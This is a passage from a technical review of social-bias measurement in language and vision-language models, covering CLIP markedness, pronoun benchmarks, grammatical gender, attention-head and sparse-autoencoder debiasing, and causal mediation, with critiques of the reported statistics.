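They then built sentences from 12 pairs of descriptions, such as "young" or "old" and "affluent" or "destitute", always ending in "person". Choosing one word from each pair gives $2^{12}=4{,}096$ sentences. For each pair, they subtracted the average valence of "person" in the 2,048 sentences with the second word from its average in the 2,048 with the first, and divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means that "person" is more pleasant after the first word. The top row shows how well each model's valence direction matches human ratings:

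| | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Cisgender, transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Affluent, destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
| White, Black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Male, female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |

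The biases against transgender and homosexual people have the same sign in all five models, unlike those for race and sex. RoBERTa's effect of 1.22 is less trustworthy than it looks, because its valence direction matches human judgements poorly. Word frequency may also contribute, since "transgender" is about 20 times as common in books as "cisgender". "Destitute" describes a bad situation, so its unpleasantness may come from its ordinary meaning rather than prejudice against poor people.

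Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues kept the descriptions in a fixed order, and trying every order would have taken about two trillion sentences. In a smaller experiment with GPT-Neo, they used five pairs in every order, which made 3,840 sentences. "Homosexual" occurred in half of these sentences but in 99.7% of the most unpleasant tenth, so the result doesn't depend on position, at least for this word.

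The method should transfer to CLIP, whose text encoder also processes "person" after the words that describe it. A researcher could fit the valence direction to end-of-sequence vectors, check it against human ratings, and then compare "a photo of a transgender person" with "a photo of a cisgender person". Projecting photographs onto the same direction would show whether images of a group share the valence of its name.

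### Who counts as "a person"

Sometimes a caption carries an association by leaving out a word. Linguists call a form marked if it has an added element, such as the "-ess" in "lioness". Similarly, people may write "a doctor" for a man and "a female doctor" for a woman. *Based on Billions of Words on the Internet, People = Men* finds a related pattern in embeddings trained on over 630 billion words, where words for people in general lie closer to words for men than to words for women.

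Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP treats photographs this way. They compared each of 86,744 face photographs with the caption "a photo of a person" and with captions that also name a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". A face counts as unmarked if the plain caption is the most similar to it. They repeated this with captions for two genders and nine age ranges, each time balancing the groups by random sampling.

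Race was unmarked, meaning that the plain caption fitted best, for 47.9% of White faces but at most 5% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino faces. Gender was unmarked for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Among people in their fifties, age was unmarked for 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women. However, boys aged 10 to 19 were more often marked by age than girls, and Black women over 50 were less often marked by gender than White men of the same age.

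These percentages record only which caption came first. "A photo of a person" may come first because it fits White faces well or because "a photo of a White person" fits them badly, perhaps because few captions contain that phrase. Each caption's similarity score would distinguish the two cases. "A photo of a male person" is also an odd phrase, so the gender result needs checking with "man" and "woman". *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* found that captions without race fitted White faces better than Black or Asian ones, which suggests that the racial pattern is not specific to one set of photographs.

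Wolfe and Caliskan also found that CLIP's embeddings of photographs of women are slightly more similar to each other than its embeddings of photographs of men, with average cosine similarities of 0.592 and 0.566. They interpret this as CLIP giving more weight to gender when the photograph shows a woman. But the photographs of women might themselves be more alike, for instance in make-up or framing, and the comparison doesn't involve text.

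Markedness affects some bias measures more than others. If every caption that mentions no gender lies somewhat closer to images of men, "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor" both score higher for men. $G$ subtracts one caption's score from the other's, so this shift cancels if it is equally large for both. An image search uses only one caption, so the shift remains and men may come up first for any occupation.

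### Pronouns and word order

Captions that differ only in a pronoun can test whether a model connects gender with the right person in a picture. *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes et al., 2023) contains 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, balanced by perceived gender. The model must choose between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". CLIP chose correctly 92% of the time when the picture showed only one person and the caption mentioned an object, such as a stethoscope, instead of a second person. It was right 79% of the time with two people of the same gender, and 36% of the time with a man and a woman, which is worse than guessing.

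An accuracy below 50% means that something is misleading the model systematically. Hall and colleagues report the average accuracy and the difference between men and women, from which it is possible to work out how often each model chose "her":

| Professional and other person | CLIP | OpenCLIP (two billion pairs) | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and woman | 88% | 98% | 90% |
| Man and woman | 82% | 72% | 36% |
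| Woman and man | 54% | 60% | 56% |
| Man and man | 30% | 44% | 4% |

In CLIP, replacing a male professional, such as a doctor, with a female one raises the share of "her" by 15 percentage points on average. Replacing the other person, such as the patient, has a much larger effect (43 points), perhaps because "her" stands next to "patient" in the caption. In BLIP-2, which writes captions word by word, replacing the professional has the larger effect (53 points against 33).

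Hall and colleagues attribute the weakness of CLIP-type models to their use of a single vector for the whole sentence, which may not preserve who "her" refers to. This can't be the whole explanation, because GIT, another model that writes captions word by word, was right only 48% of the time on pictures of a man and a woman. CLIP recognised "her" more reliably than "his", yet it tended to rank pictures of male professionals higher when the caption was "the doctor and their patient". All six CLIP-type models favoured male professionals in the first five results, though the degree varied widely between occupations.

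The pronoun captions differ by a word, so they don't isolate word order. The Winoground benchmark isolates it by pairing captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". According to Hall and colleagues, leading image-text models of the time rarely did better than chance at matching such captions to the right pictures, although a later analysis attributed some of the failures to unusual images.

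If word order has little influence on CLIP's sentence vector, a caption's social associations must come mainly from which words it contains. "A woman examining a man" and "a man examining a woman" would get nearly the same vector, so neither vector could encode a stereotype about who examines whom. Winoground doesn't measure this, since its captions aren't about social groups. The direct test is to compute $H$ for many such pairs, using photographs in which either the woman or the man is the doctor. Large differences between the two kinds of photograph would show that the encoder uses word order.

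### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and French, every noun has a gender, including nouns for things. "Enfermera" (female nurse) lies close to words for women because it means a woman, so that closeness isn't evidence of a stereotype. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates grammatical gender from gender in meaning. Zhou, Shi and colleagues learned a grammatical direction $d_g$ from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, most of them for things, and a second direction $d_p$ from pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man). The two directions overlap (cosine similarity 0.39), and projecting $d_g$ out of $d_p$ leaves a direction $d_s$ for gender in meaning alone.

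In the Spanish examples that Zhou and colleagues plotted, words for objects such as "map" and "spoon" lie near zero on $d_s$. The masculine and feminine forms of an occupation lie on opposite sides of zero, with the feminine forms further out. When they aligned Spanish with English embeddings, "lawyer" was closer to the masculine "abogado" than to the feminine "abogada", while "nurse" was closer to the feminine form of its Spanish translation.

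They also tested translation by analogy. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine "buena", the correct answer is "doctora". The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct word, so it is 1 if that word always comes first. In Spanish, the score was 0.69 for masculine occupations and 0.21 for feminine ones. In French, it was 0.65 for masculine occupations and 0.17 for feminine ones. Part of this gap may arise because a masculine form such as the Spanish "doctor" can mean either a male doctor or a doctor of any gender.

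Gender associations don't require grammatical gender. *Gender Bias in Turkish Word Embeddings* reports them in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, in word frequency, meaning, parts of speech and suffixes. Like the Spanish and French results, these come from static text embeddings, so they can't show whether grammatical gender changes how an image-text model matches images with text.

To test whether grammatical gender influences a multilingual version of CLIP, a researcher could compare the same pictures of women and men at computers with "la computadora" and "el ordenador". If $H$ differs from zero in a consistent direction for many such pairs of nouns, grammatical gender is influencing the match. For the nurses and doctors, comparing "enfermera" with "doctor" would confound occupation with stated gender. The researcher should instead compare "enfermera" with "doctora" and "enfermero"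 with "doctor", and compute $G$ separately for each pair.

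## Locating bias in the attention heads and features of an image encoder

The other factor of the gap $G$ is the difference between the average image embeddings of the female and male doctors. The image encoder builds each embedding step by step, so researchers can check whether a few parts of the encoder produce most of this difference. They have examined single neurons, attention heads, and features that a second network extracts from the finished embedding.

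### Multimodal neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the pictures that most strongly activate each neuron in versions of CLIP with an older type of image encoder, the ResNet. Many neurons responded to a topic in any form. One responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Of 50 neurons sampled from the last convolutional layer, 76% had a clear meaning and another 18% mixed several recognisable ones.

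Some neurons responded to one gender and to concepts associated with it, and others responded to age. Ethnicity was represented mostly by neurons that responded to regions of the world. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

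Knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to tell how it affects the model's labels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* points out that a neuron for hateful content could even be helpful, by matching a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Failing to find a neuron for a concept is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept. OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco in CLIP, although the model often recognised photographs taken there, perhaps because it encodes the city as a direction across many neurons.

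### Splitting the image embedding into a sum

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the class token's vector instead of replacing it. The final embedding is therefore a sum, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used to study CLIP's parts separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

$$v=Pz_0+\sum_{l,h}c^{l,h}+\sum_{l}m^{l}$$

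Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $P$ is the final projection into the space that images share with text, $c^{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the contribution of that layer's feed-forward network. A head's contribution is in turn a sum over the positions in the picture:

$$c^{l,h}=\sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention from the class token to position $i$, $z_i$ is the vector at that position before the layer, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is a learned matrix.

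Since every contribution lies in the shared space, it has a dot product with any text embedding, and $G$ splits in the same way. With $t=e_{\text{nurse}}-e_{\text{doctor}}$, a head's share of the gap is

$$G^{l,h}=(\bar c_F^{\,l,h}-\bar c_M^{\,l,h})\cdot t$$

where $\bar c_F$ and $\bar c_M$ are the head's average contributions for women and men, after dividing each contribution by the length of the photograph's full embedding. The shares of all parts add up to $G$. They cover only direct effects, however. If a head in an early layer detects long hair and a head in the last layer passes this on, the formula credits the last layer.

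Researchers can test a part of the encoder with mean ablation, which replaces the part's contribution for each photograph with its average over many photographs, so that the contribution no longer varies between them. Suppose a head raises the score for "nurse" over "doctor" by 0.030 for photographs of women and 0.010 for photographs of men. If the set contains equal numbers of both, mean ablation changes the head's contribution to 0.020 for every photograph. The average score stays the same, but the head no longer contributes to the gap between women and men.

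Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation to find out which layers matter. When they replaced the contributions of all feed-forward networks in the ViT-L-14 model with their means, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. The 64 heads in those four layers therefore contribute most of what distinguishes one embedding from another.

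### Labelling heads with words

TextSpan, an algorithm from the same paper, describes a head in words. It takes the head's contributions to the encoder's representations of a set of photographs, along with a list of candidate descriptions (about 3,500 in the original version).

1. For each description, calculate the dot product of its embedding with every contribution, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across the photographs.
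2. Remove the component along the chosen description from all contributions and all remaining descriptions, so that the next choice isn't a near-synonym.
3. Repeat until the head has enough descriptions, for example 60.

In ViT-L-14, the top descriptions for one head were of shapes, such as "A semicircular arch". Other heads specialised in colours, places or counting, but not every head had a clear theme. A head can only receive descriptions from the list, so a head that separates women from men might get a label about clothes if no description mentions gender.

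Gandelsman and colleagues then used the labels to reduce a bias that doesn't involve people. CLIP tends to mistake waterbirds for land birds on land backgrounds, and land birds for waterbirds on water backgrounds. Ablating the heads that specialise in places raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so without a control, an improvement after ablation is weak evidence that the ablated heads were a source of the bias.

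### Ranking the heads for gender

Yasser and colleagues applied this approach to gender and age in a ViT-L-14 model trained on two billion image-caption pairs. They used 25,416 photographs from FACET, covering 42 occupations. To rank the heads, they wrote five phrases for each occupation and each demographic group, such as "Doctor", "Physician" and "MD", and used the average embedding of each set as a concept direction.

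For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions to all photographs of that occupation, then calculated the average's cosine similarity to the occupation's direction and to each demographic direction. A head became a candidate if, for at least one occupation, its similarity to the occupation's direction reached a minimum and its similarity to the closest demographic direction exceeded its similarity to the second closest by a minimum amount. The second condition excludes heads that respond equally to all groups.

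This ranking averages over women and men together, so a head that treats both the same could still pass if, for example, its contribution to all nurse pictures resembles the word "woman". The share $G^{l,h}$ would be a more direct criterion because it compares the two groups.

The ranking selected four heads for gender: two in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). Head 4 in layer 23 (L23H4) also received TextSpan labels about gender, including "A photo of a woman", after the researchers added occupations and demographic groups to the list of descriptions.

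### Measuring the effect with Cramér's V

To measure bias in the labels, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V. For the photographs of doctors, they made a table with a row for each gender and a column for each label the model assigned. If $O_{gk}$ is the number of people of gender $g$ with label $k$, and $E_{gk}$ is the number expected if gender made no difference, then

$$\chi^2=\sum_{g,k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(R,K)-1)}}$$

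for $N$ photographs, $R$ groups and $K$ labels. $V$ is 0 if the groups get the same labels equally often and 1 if they never share a label.

Suppose the model labels 80 of 100 female doctors and 40 of 100 male doctors as nurses, and the rest as doctors. Without a gender difference, each group would have 60 nurse labels and 40 doctor labels. Each of the four counts differs from its expected value by 20, so $\chi^2=2\times400/60+2\times400/40=33.3$ and $V=\sqrt{33.3/200}=0.41$.

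$V$ has no sign, so it doesn't show which group a label favours. It is also above zero by chance in small samples. For the 359 doctors in the FACET photographs, with ten labels in use, chance alone would give about 0.16. Comparing $V$ before and after an ablation on the same photographs is therefore safer than interpreting a single value.

The labels differed significantly by gender in 19 of the 42 occupations and by age in only 7. As a control, Yasser and colleagues ablated randomly chosen heads from the same layers, ten times for each attribute:

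| | Accuracy | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: original model | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Gender: four selected heads ablated | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Gender: four random heads ablated | 64.16% | 0.381 |
| Age: original model | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Age: three selected heads ablated | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Age: three random heads ablated | 63.87% | 0.226 |

Ablating the four gender heads reduced $V$ by 0.019, or 5%. This effect is small but specific to these heads, since the random results had a standard deviation of only 0.002.

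The overall value of 0.381 is hard to interpret because it can't be an average over the occupations. Even the 19 occupations with significant gender differences average at most 0.276, judging by the five highest values in the paper. The overall value presumably comes from a single table of all photographs. In that case even a perfect classifier would have a $V$ above zero, because women and men are unevenly spread across the occupations (the craftsmen, for example, include 598 men and 158 women). Ablation shouldn't remove the part of $V$ due to this imbalance, so the 5% probably understates the effect on the model's mistakes.

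### One head and the female doctors

The effect on individual occupations is much larger. The original model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. These are the results for doctors after ablating each head alone and all four together:

| Heads ablated | $V$ | Women labelled doctor | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled doctor | Men labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
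| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| L23H4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| L21H2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| L21H10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% | 38.9% |
| L22H14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Ablating L23H4 alone nearly doubled the share of female doctors with the correct label. Yasser and colleagues attribute 87% of the reduction in $V$ to this head, because ablating it alone lowered $V$ by 0.162 and ablating all four heads lowered it by 0.187. But the four separate reductions add up to 0.246, so the heads' effects overlap and shares calculated this way total more than 100%. With all four ablated, women were still 18.6 percentage points more likely than men to get the label "nurse", down from 38.8, so about half of the difference comes from other parts of the model.

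Although accuracy improved for doctors, ablating all four heads reduced it by 5.4 points for nurses, because gender had been helping the model recognise female nurses. Before ablation, the model labelled 83.1% of female nurses correctly, but only 44.9% of male nurses. Across the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, accuracy rose in 11, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. Among craftsmen, ablating L23H4 led the model to label about 12 more women correctly, but about 17 fewer men.

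The choice of average may explain why the labels of male doctors hardly changed. Yasser and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with its average over all the photographs. If most of the photographs show men, as they do among the craftsmen, this average is closer to a typical man's value, so ablation changes women's embeddings more than men's. Repeating the ablation with an average that weights women and men equally would show how large this effect is.

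### Thresholds chosen on the test photographs

Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that reduced $V$ most without lowering accuracy. They chose it using the same photographs they used to report the result, which tends to exaggerate the effect. They acknowledge the problem but argue that the random heads provide an independent check. The check is only partly independent, because they drew the random heads ten times without choosing the best draw. A fairer test would give random heads the same number of attempts and keep the best, or set the thresholds on half of the photographs and measure $V$ on the other half.

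The tuning casts more doubt on the ranking than on L23H4. The last layer has only 16 heads, so a search through so many combinations might have found this head even with a poor ranking. Even then, L23H4 would still have a large effect on the doctors. Ablating the 64 heads of the last four layers one at a time would take far fewer runs than the search and would show whether the ranking missed any head of similar importance.

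Results from the ViT-L-14 model trained on the two-billion-pair dataset may also be cleaner than those from other models, because the roles of its heads are less entangled. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) measures this entanglement in six CLIP models and reports the lowest score, 0.343, for this one. The four smaller models score between 0.437 and 0.541.

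### An earlier search with held-out occupations

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) located demographic bias in the attention heads of three OpenCLIP models. It used generated pictures of women and men in 177 occupations, choosing the heads on 25 occupations and testing them on the other 152 to avoid tuning on the test data. Yasser and colleagues describe their study as the first attempt to locate demographic bias in the components of an image encoder like CLIP's, but it came a year later. By then, researchers had also found heads linked to gender in the language model GPT-2.

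Their method uses pictures that contradict a stereotype, such as female lawyers. It compares the heads that contribute most when CLIP labels such pictures wrongly with those that contribute most when it labels them correctly. Heads prominent in the mistakes count as gender heads, and heads prominent in the correct answers count as occupation heads. Yeo and colleagues then ablated the gender heads and, in a second step, strengthened the part of the occupation heads' output that distinguishes the occupations. The table gives the average difference in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points:

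| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3 | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| Gender heads ablated | 10.9 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| Both steps | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Both steps on random heads | 12.2 | 14.6 | 15.0 |

Ablation alone reduced the difference by about a third in the smallest model and by less than a fifth in the others. The control with random heads also includes the second step, so it can't show how much ablating random heads alone would reduce the difference. In the smallest model, applying both steps to random heads produced more than half of the full method's improvement.

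The effects look larger for the ten most biased occupations but are less informative. In the smallest model, ablating the gender heads reduced the difference from 74.0 to 43.9 points, while applying both steps to random heads reduced it to 30.5 points. This may be partly because occupations selected for extreme differences tend to become less extreme after any disturbance.

Yeo and colleagues also tested the chosen heads on real photographs by searching FairFace portraits for words such as "evil" and "smart". Ablating the heads reduced the gender skew (MaxSkew@1000) from 0.31 to 0.17 in the smallest model, from 0.30 to 0.26 in the middle one and from 0.13 to 0.12 in the largest. Ablating heads that people had picked by reading their TextSpan labels gave the same results in the smallest and middle models. The small model's result doesn't carry over to the largest, so gender seems easier to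 localise in some models than in others.

### Why the age heads had little effect

Ablating the three heads that Yasser and colleagues selected for age barely changed the overall $V$. It didn't help with the largest age difference either. The model recognised 89.3% of young security guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and ablation left the second figure unchanged. However, there were only 29 older guards, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points of that figure.

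L23H4 was also one of the three age heads. Ablating all three reduced the gender $V$ by 0.015, nearly as much as ablating the four gender heads, and Yasser and colleagues attribute this largely to L23H4. They suggest that many heads each encode a little about age, but acknowledge that their ranking may simply work less well for age.

The second explanation is plausible because the ranking depends on text descriptions. In the earlier comparison, text prompts identified gender almost as well as a trained classifier but were far worse at identifying age. Directions made from phrases such as "Middle-aged person" may therefore miss the heads that encode age in photographs. Ranking the heads with age directions from labelled photographs would test this.

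### Sparse autoencoders

Ablating a head removes everything that the head distinguishes, which may include hair and clothing as well as gender. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these ingredients. It turns an embedding $v$ into a longer list of features $f$ and then reconstructs the embedding from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b_1)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_2$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ to minimise

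$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. Each active feature adds its own direction to the embedding, so a researcher can look at the pictures that activate it most, name it, and change it separately. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening features such as "bearded" affected a gender classifier, but the effect eventually levelled off.

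An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used such features to reduce bias in CLIP. They trained an autoencoder on 86,744 face photographs from FairFace, giving it eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions. Training needed no demographic labels, but choosing the features did. A feature qualified for a group if it was active in at least 90% of that group's photographs and in less than 90% of every other group's. They picked the qualifying feature with the highest average activation.

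This rule is looser than it sounds, since a feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men would qualify. The features also depend on the training pictures. In an autoencoder trained on celebrity portraits, a feature for women also encoded a hairstyle.

To reduce a bias, An and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, reconstructed the embedding, and mixed the result with the original:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

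With $\alpha=0.6$ in the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, the gender skew (MaxSkew@1000) fell from 0.219 to 0.142 for searches with adjectives and from 0.335 to 0.215 for occupations. For activities it stayed about the same. These improvements don't show that the gender features caused the bias, because the reconstruction changes the embedding as well. The comparison with randomly chosen features, here with $\alpha=1$, separates the two effects:

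| | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender skew | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Age skew | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.727 | 0.878 |
| Race skew | 0.576 | 0.568 | 0.630 | 0.435 |

Switching off the gender features reduced the gender skew no more than switching off random features did, so almost all of the improvement must come from the reconstruction. An and colleagues write that the gender features show specificity, but these numbers don't support that for the image encoder. Switching off the age features reduced the gender skew more than switching off the gender features did, perhaps because 10 of the 25 age features they examined responded more to one gender.

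For age and race, the chosen features did have an effect of their own. Attention heads showed the opposite pattern, with gender easier to localise than age. The two studies used different models and measures, but they also selected their components differently. An and colleagues used photographs labelled by age, while the other study ranked heads using words.

On a set of ten easily recognised object classes, switching off the features lowered CLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5% with $\alpha=0.6$, but to 59.1% with $\alpha=1$. The clearest effects for age and race, which came with $\alpha=1$, were therefore measured on badly damaged embeddings, and the effects were smaller with $\alpha=0.6$. The embeddings also kept most of their information about gender with $\alpha=0.6$, as the accuracy of a gender classifier trained on them fell only from 95.9% to 95.2%.

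An and colleagues also applied the method to the image encoder of LLaVA. Originally, the model's answers to 62% of questions about traits, skills and occupations differed significantly between pictures of women and men. With $\alpha=0.6$, this share fell to 50% and the score on a general test of perception and reasoning barely changed. With $\alpha=1$, the share fell to 41%, but the general score dropped by a fifth. In InternVL2, another generative model, switching off gender features improved answers to questions about age as well as gender, so the effect was again not specific to gender.

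*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes using the autoencoder's encoder weights to select features and project them out. This should avoid much of the damage from reconstruction, and the paper reports large fairness gains on celebrity portraits and FairFace with no loss of task accuracy. Researchers would still need to project out random features for comparison before attributing such gains to the selected ones.

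## Dividing a bias between the vision and language parts of a model

Yasser and colleagues could trace part of the doctors' gap to one attention head because CLIP directly compares the image embedding with the words. In a generative model such as LLaVA, a large language model turns the image encoder's output into an answer, so a bias may come from either part. Researchers have tried since 2020 to divide such biases between the two parts and have reached opposite conclusions.

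### Causal mediation in numbers

Causal mediation analysis, which researchers had already applied to the language model GPT-2, splits the effect of a changed input into the part that passes through a chosen component and the rest. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a female doctor and the question "Is there a female doctor in the photo?", and it scores "yes" 2.0 higher than "no". Replacing "female" with "male" in the question lowers the difference to 0.5, so the total effect is −1.5.

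To find out how much of this passes through one layer, the researcher asks the "male" question again but overwrites the layer's activations with those recorded during the "female" question. Let $Y(q,m)$ be the score when the model receives question $q$ and the layer has the activations from question $m$, with 0 for the original question and 1 for the changed one. Then

$$\text{total}=Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)$$
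$$\text{indirect}=Y(1,1)-Y(1,0),\qquad \text{direct}=Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$$

If the overwritten run gives 1.1, the indirect effect is 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, or 40% of the total. The direct effect, through everything else, is 1.1 − 2.0 = −0.9.

If the overwritten run gives 2.3 instead, the indirect effect is −1.8 and the direct effect is +0.3. The layer's share is then 120%, because the other pathways work in the opposite direction. The shares of successive layers don't add up to 100%, because the same signal passes through them all and is counted in each one.

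Some researchers keep the original question and insert the activations from the changed one. If this lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.6, the indirect effect is −0.4. Adding the direct effect of −0.9 gives −1.3, which no longer matches the total effect of −1.5.

### Contrary visual evidence

Before anyone applied mediation to image-text models, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) extended the embedding association test to ViLBERT and VisualBERT in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*. In these fusion models, the embedding of "lawyer" depends on whether the picture beside it shows a man or a woman. Let $X$ be words for men and $Y$ words for women. For a word $w$, let $s_{\text{men}}(w)$ be its association test score when the embeddings of both sets of occupations come from pictures of men, $s_{\text{women}}(w)$ its score with pictures of women, and $s_{\text{all}}(w)$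 its score with both.

The first test pools all the pictures and asks whether the bias exists at all:

$$\sum_{x\in X}s_{\text{all}}(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s_{\text{all}}(y)$$

The second compares words for men only with pictures of men, and words for women only with pictures of women:

$$\sum_{x\in X}s_{\text{men}}(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s_{\text{women}}(y)$$

"Woman" is thus compared with "lawyer" beside a female lawyer and "teacher" beside a female teacher. If the picture could overrule the stereotype, the effect should shrink. These are the effect sizes for gender and occupation, with pictures from Google Images:

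| Embedding | VisualBERT: all pictures | VisualBERT: matching pictures | ViLBERT: all pictures | ViLBERT: matching pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Sentence | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Word in a sentence | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.55 | 1.64 |

The matching pictures made almost no difference. ViLBERT's association of men with careers and women with family weakened from 1.05 to 0.89 for single words, but its association of Black women's names with anger rose from 0.26 to 1.61. Ross and colleagues conclude that contrary evidence weakens biases only somewhat.

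Their third test measures how much an association changes when the pictures switch from one gender to the other:

$$\frac12\Big|\sum_{x\in X}\big[s_{\text{men}}(x)-s_{\text{women}}(x)\big]\Big|+\frac12\Big|\sum_{y\in Y}\big[s_{\text{women}}(y)-s_{\text{men}}(y)\big]\Big|$$

For occupations in ViLBERT, the effect sizes were between −0.25 and 0.40 with Google's pictures but between 1.80 and 1.94 with pictures from Conceptual Captions, part of the model's training data. The paper's main text concludes that biases come mostly from language, while a table caption says that vision plays a significant role. The published effect sizes can't be used to decide between these claims. The formula adds up absolute values and can't give a negative result, but several of the published effect sizes are negative, so they must come from some other calculation. Even a result of zero would show only that the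 picture has no influence when the model processes it, because the word's association may have come from pictures seen in training.

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, separated the two kinds of context in VL-BERT, a fusion model that fills in hidden words. They hid the object in captions such as "The person is carrying a purse" and recorded the probability $P(E)$ that the model gave to the correct word $E$. For language context, they changed "person" to "woman" or "man" and averaged over the same pictures. For visual context, they kept "person" and used pictures of women or of men. In both cases the bias simplifies to

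$$B(E)=\ln\frac{P(E\mid\text{woman})}{P(E\mid\text{man})}$$

If "purse" has a probability of 0.20 with a woman and 0.05 with a man, $B$ is ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.39. Gender mostly had a similar effect whether it appeared in the caption or the picture. "Purse" became more likely with a woman in either case, while "suit" and "wine" changed little. For some pictures of a person holding one object, the model gave a higher probability to a different object that fitted the gender stereotype.

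A third score compares VL-BERT with BERT, a similar model trained only on text. For most of 40 objects that people consider masculine or feminine, training with pictures shifted the association towards men. The model still associated cats with women, but less strongly. The visual results are weaker evidence, because they rest on six pictures of women and six of men for each of only six objects, and the pictures differ in more than gender. Srinivasan and Bisk say in their title that the biases compound, but they never changed the caption and the picture together to see whether the effects add up.

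### Image features in an object detector

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, did change both. They studied GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a typed list of categories such as "handbag" and "fork". It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion module that lets the two exchange information. Their bias score adds up, over all objects $o$, the difference between the false positive rates for pictures of men and of women:

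$$\text{Bias}=\sum_o\big|\text{FPR}(o,\text{men})-\text{FPR}(o,\text{women})\big|$$

A false positive is an object the model reports that isn't in the picture. GLIP tended to produce false positives for furniture and pets in pictures of women, and for vehicles in pictures of men.

On COCO photographs, the bias was 1.434. Masking the pixels of people lowered it by 33%, to 0.967, and replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person" lowered it by 15%, to 1.212. On a smaller dataset, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 13% and 6%. Making both changes reduced the bias more than either alone, but by less than the sum of the two reductions. The vision and language parts are therefore biased in the same direction, and their biases overlap.

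Since the score can't be negative for any object, chance alone produces some "bias". On COCO, comparing two random halves of the men's pictures gave a score of 0.278, and comparing two halves of the women's gave 0.359. The score after masking is still about three times as high as these baselines, which fits the earlier finding that backgrounds and silhouettes reveal a person's gender label.

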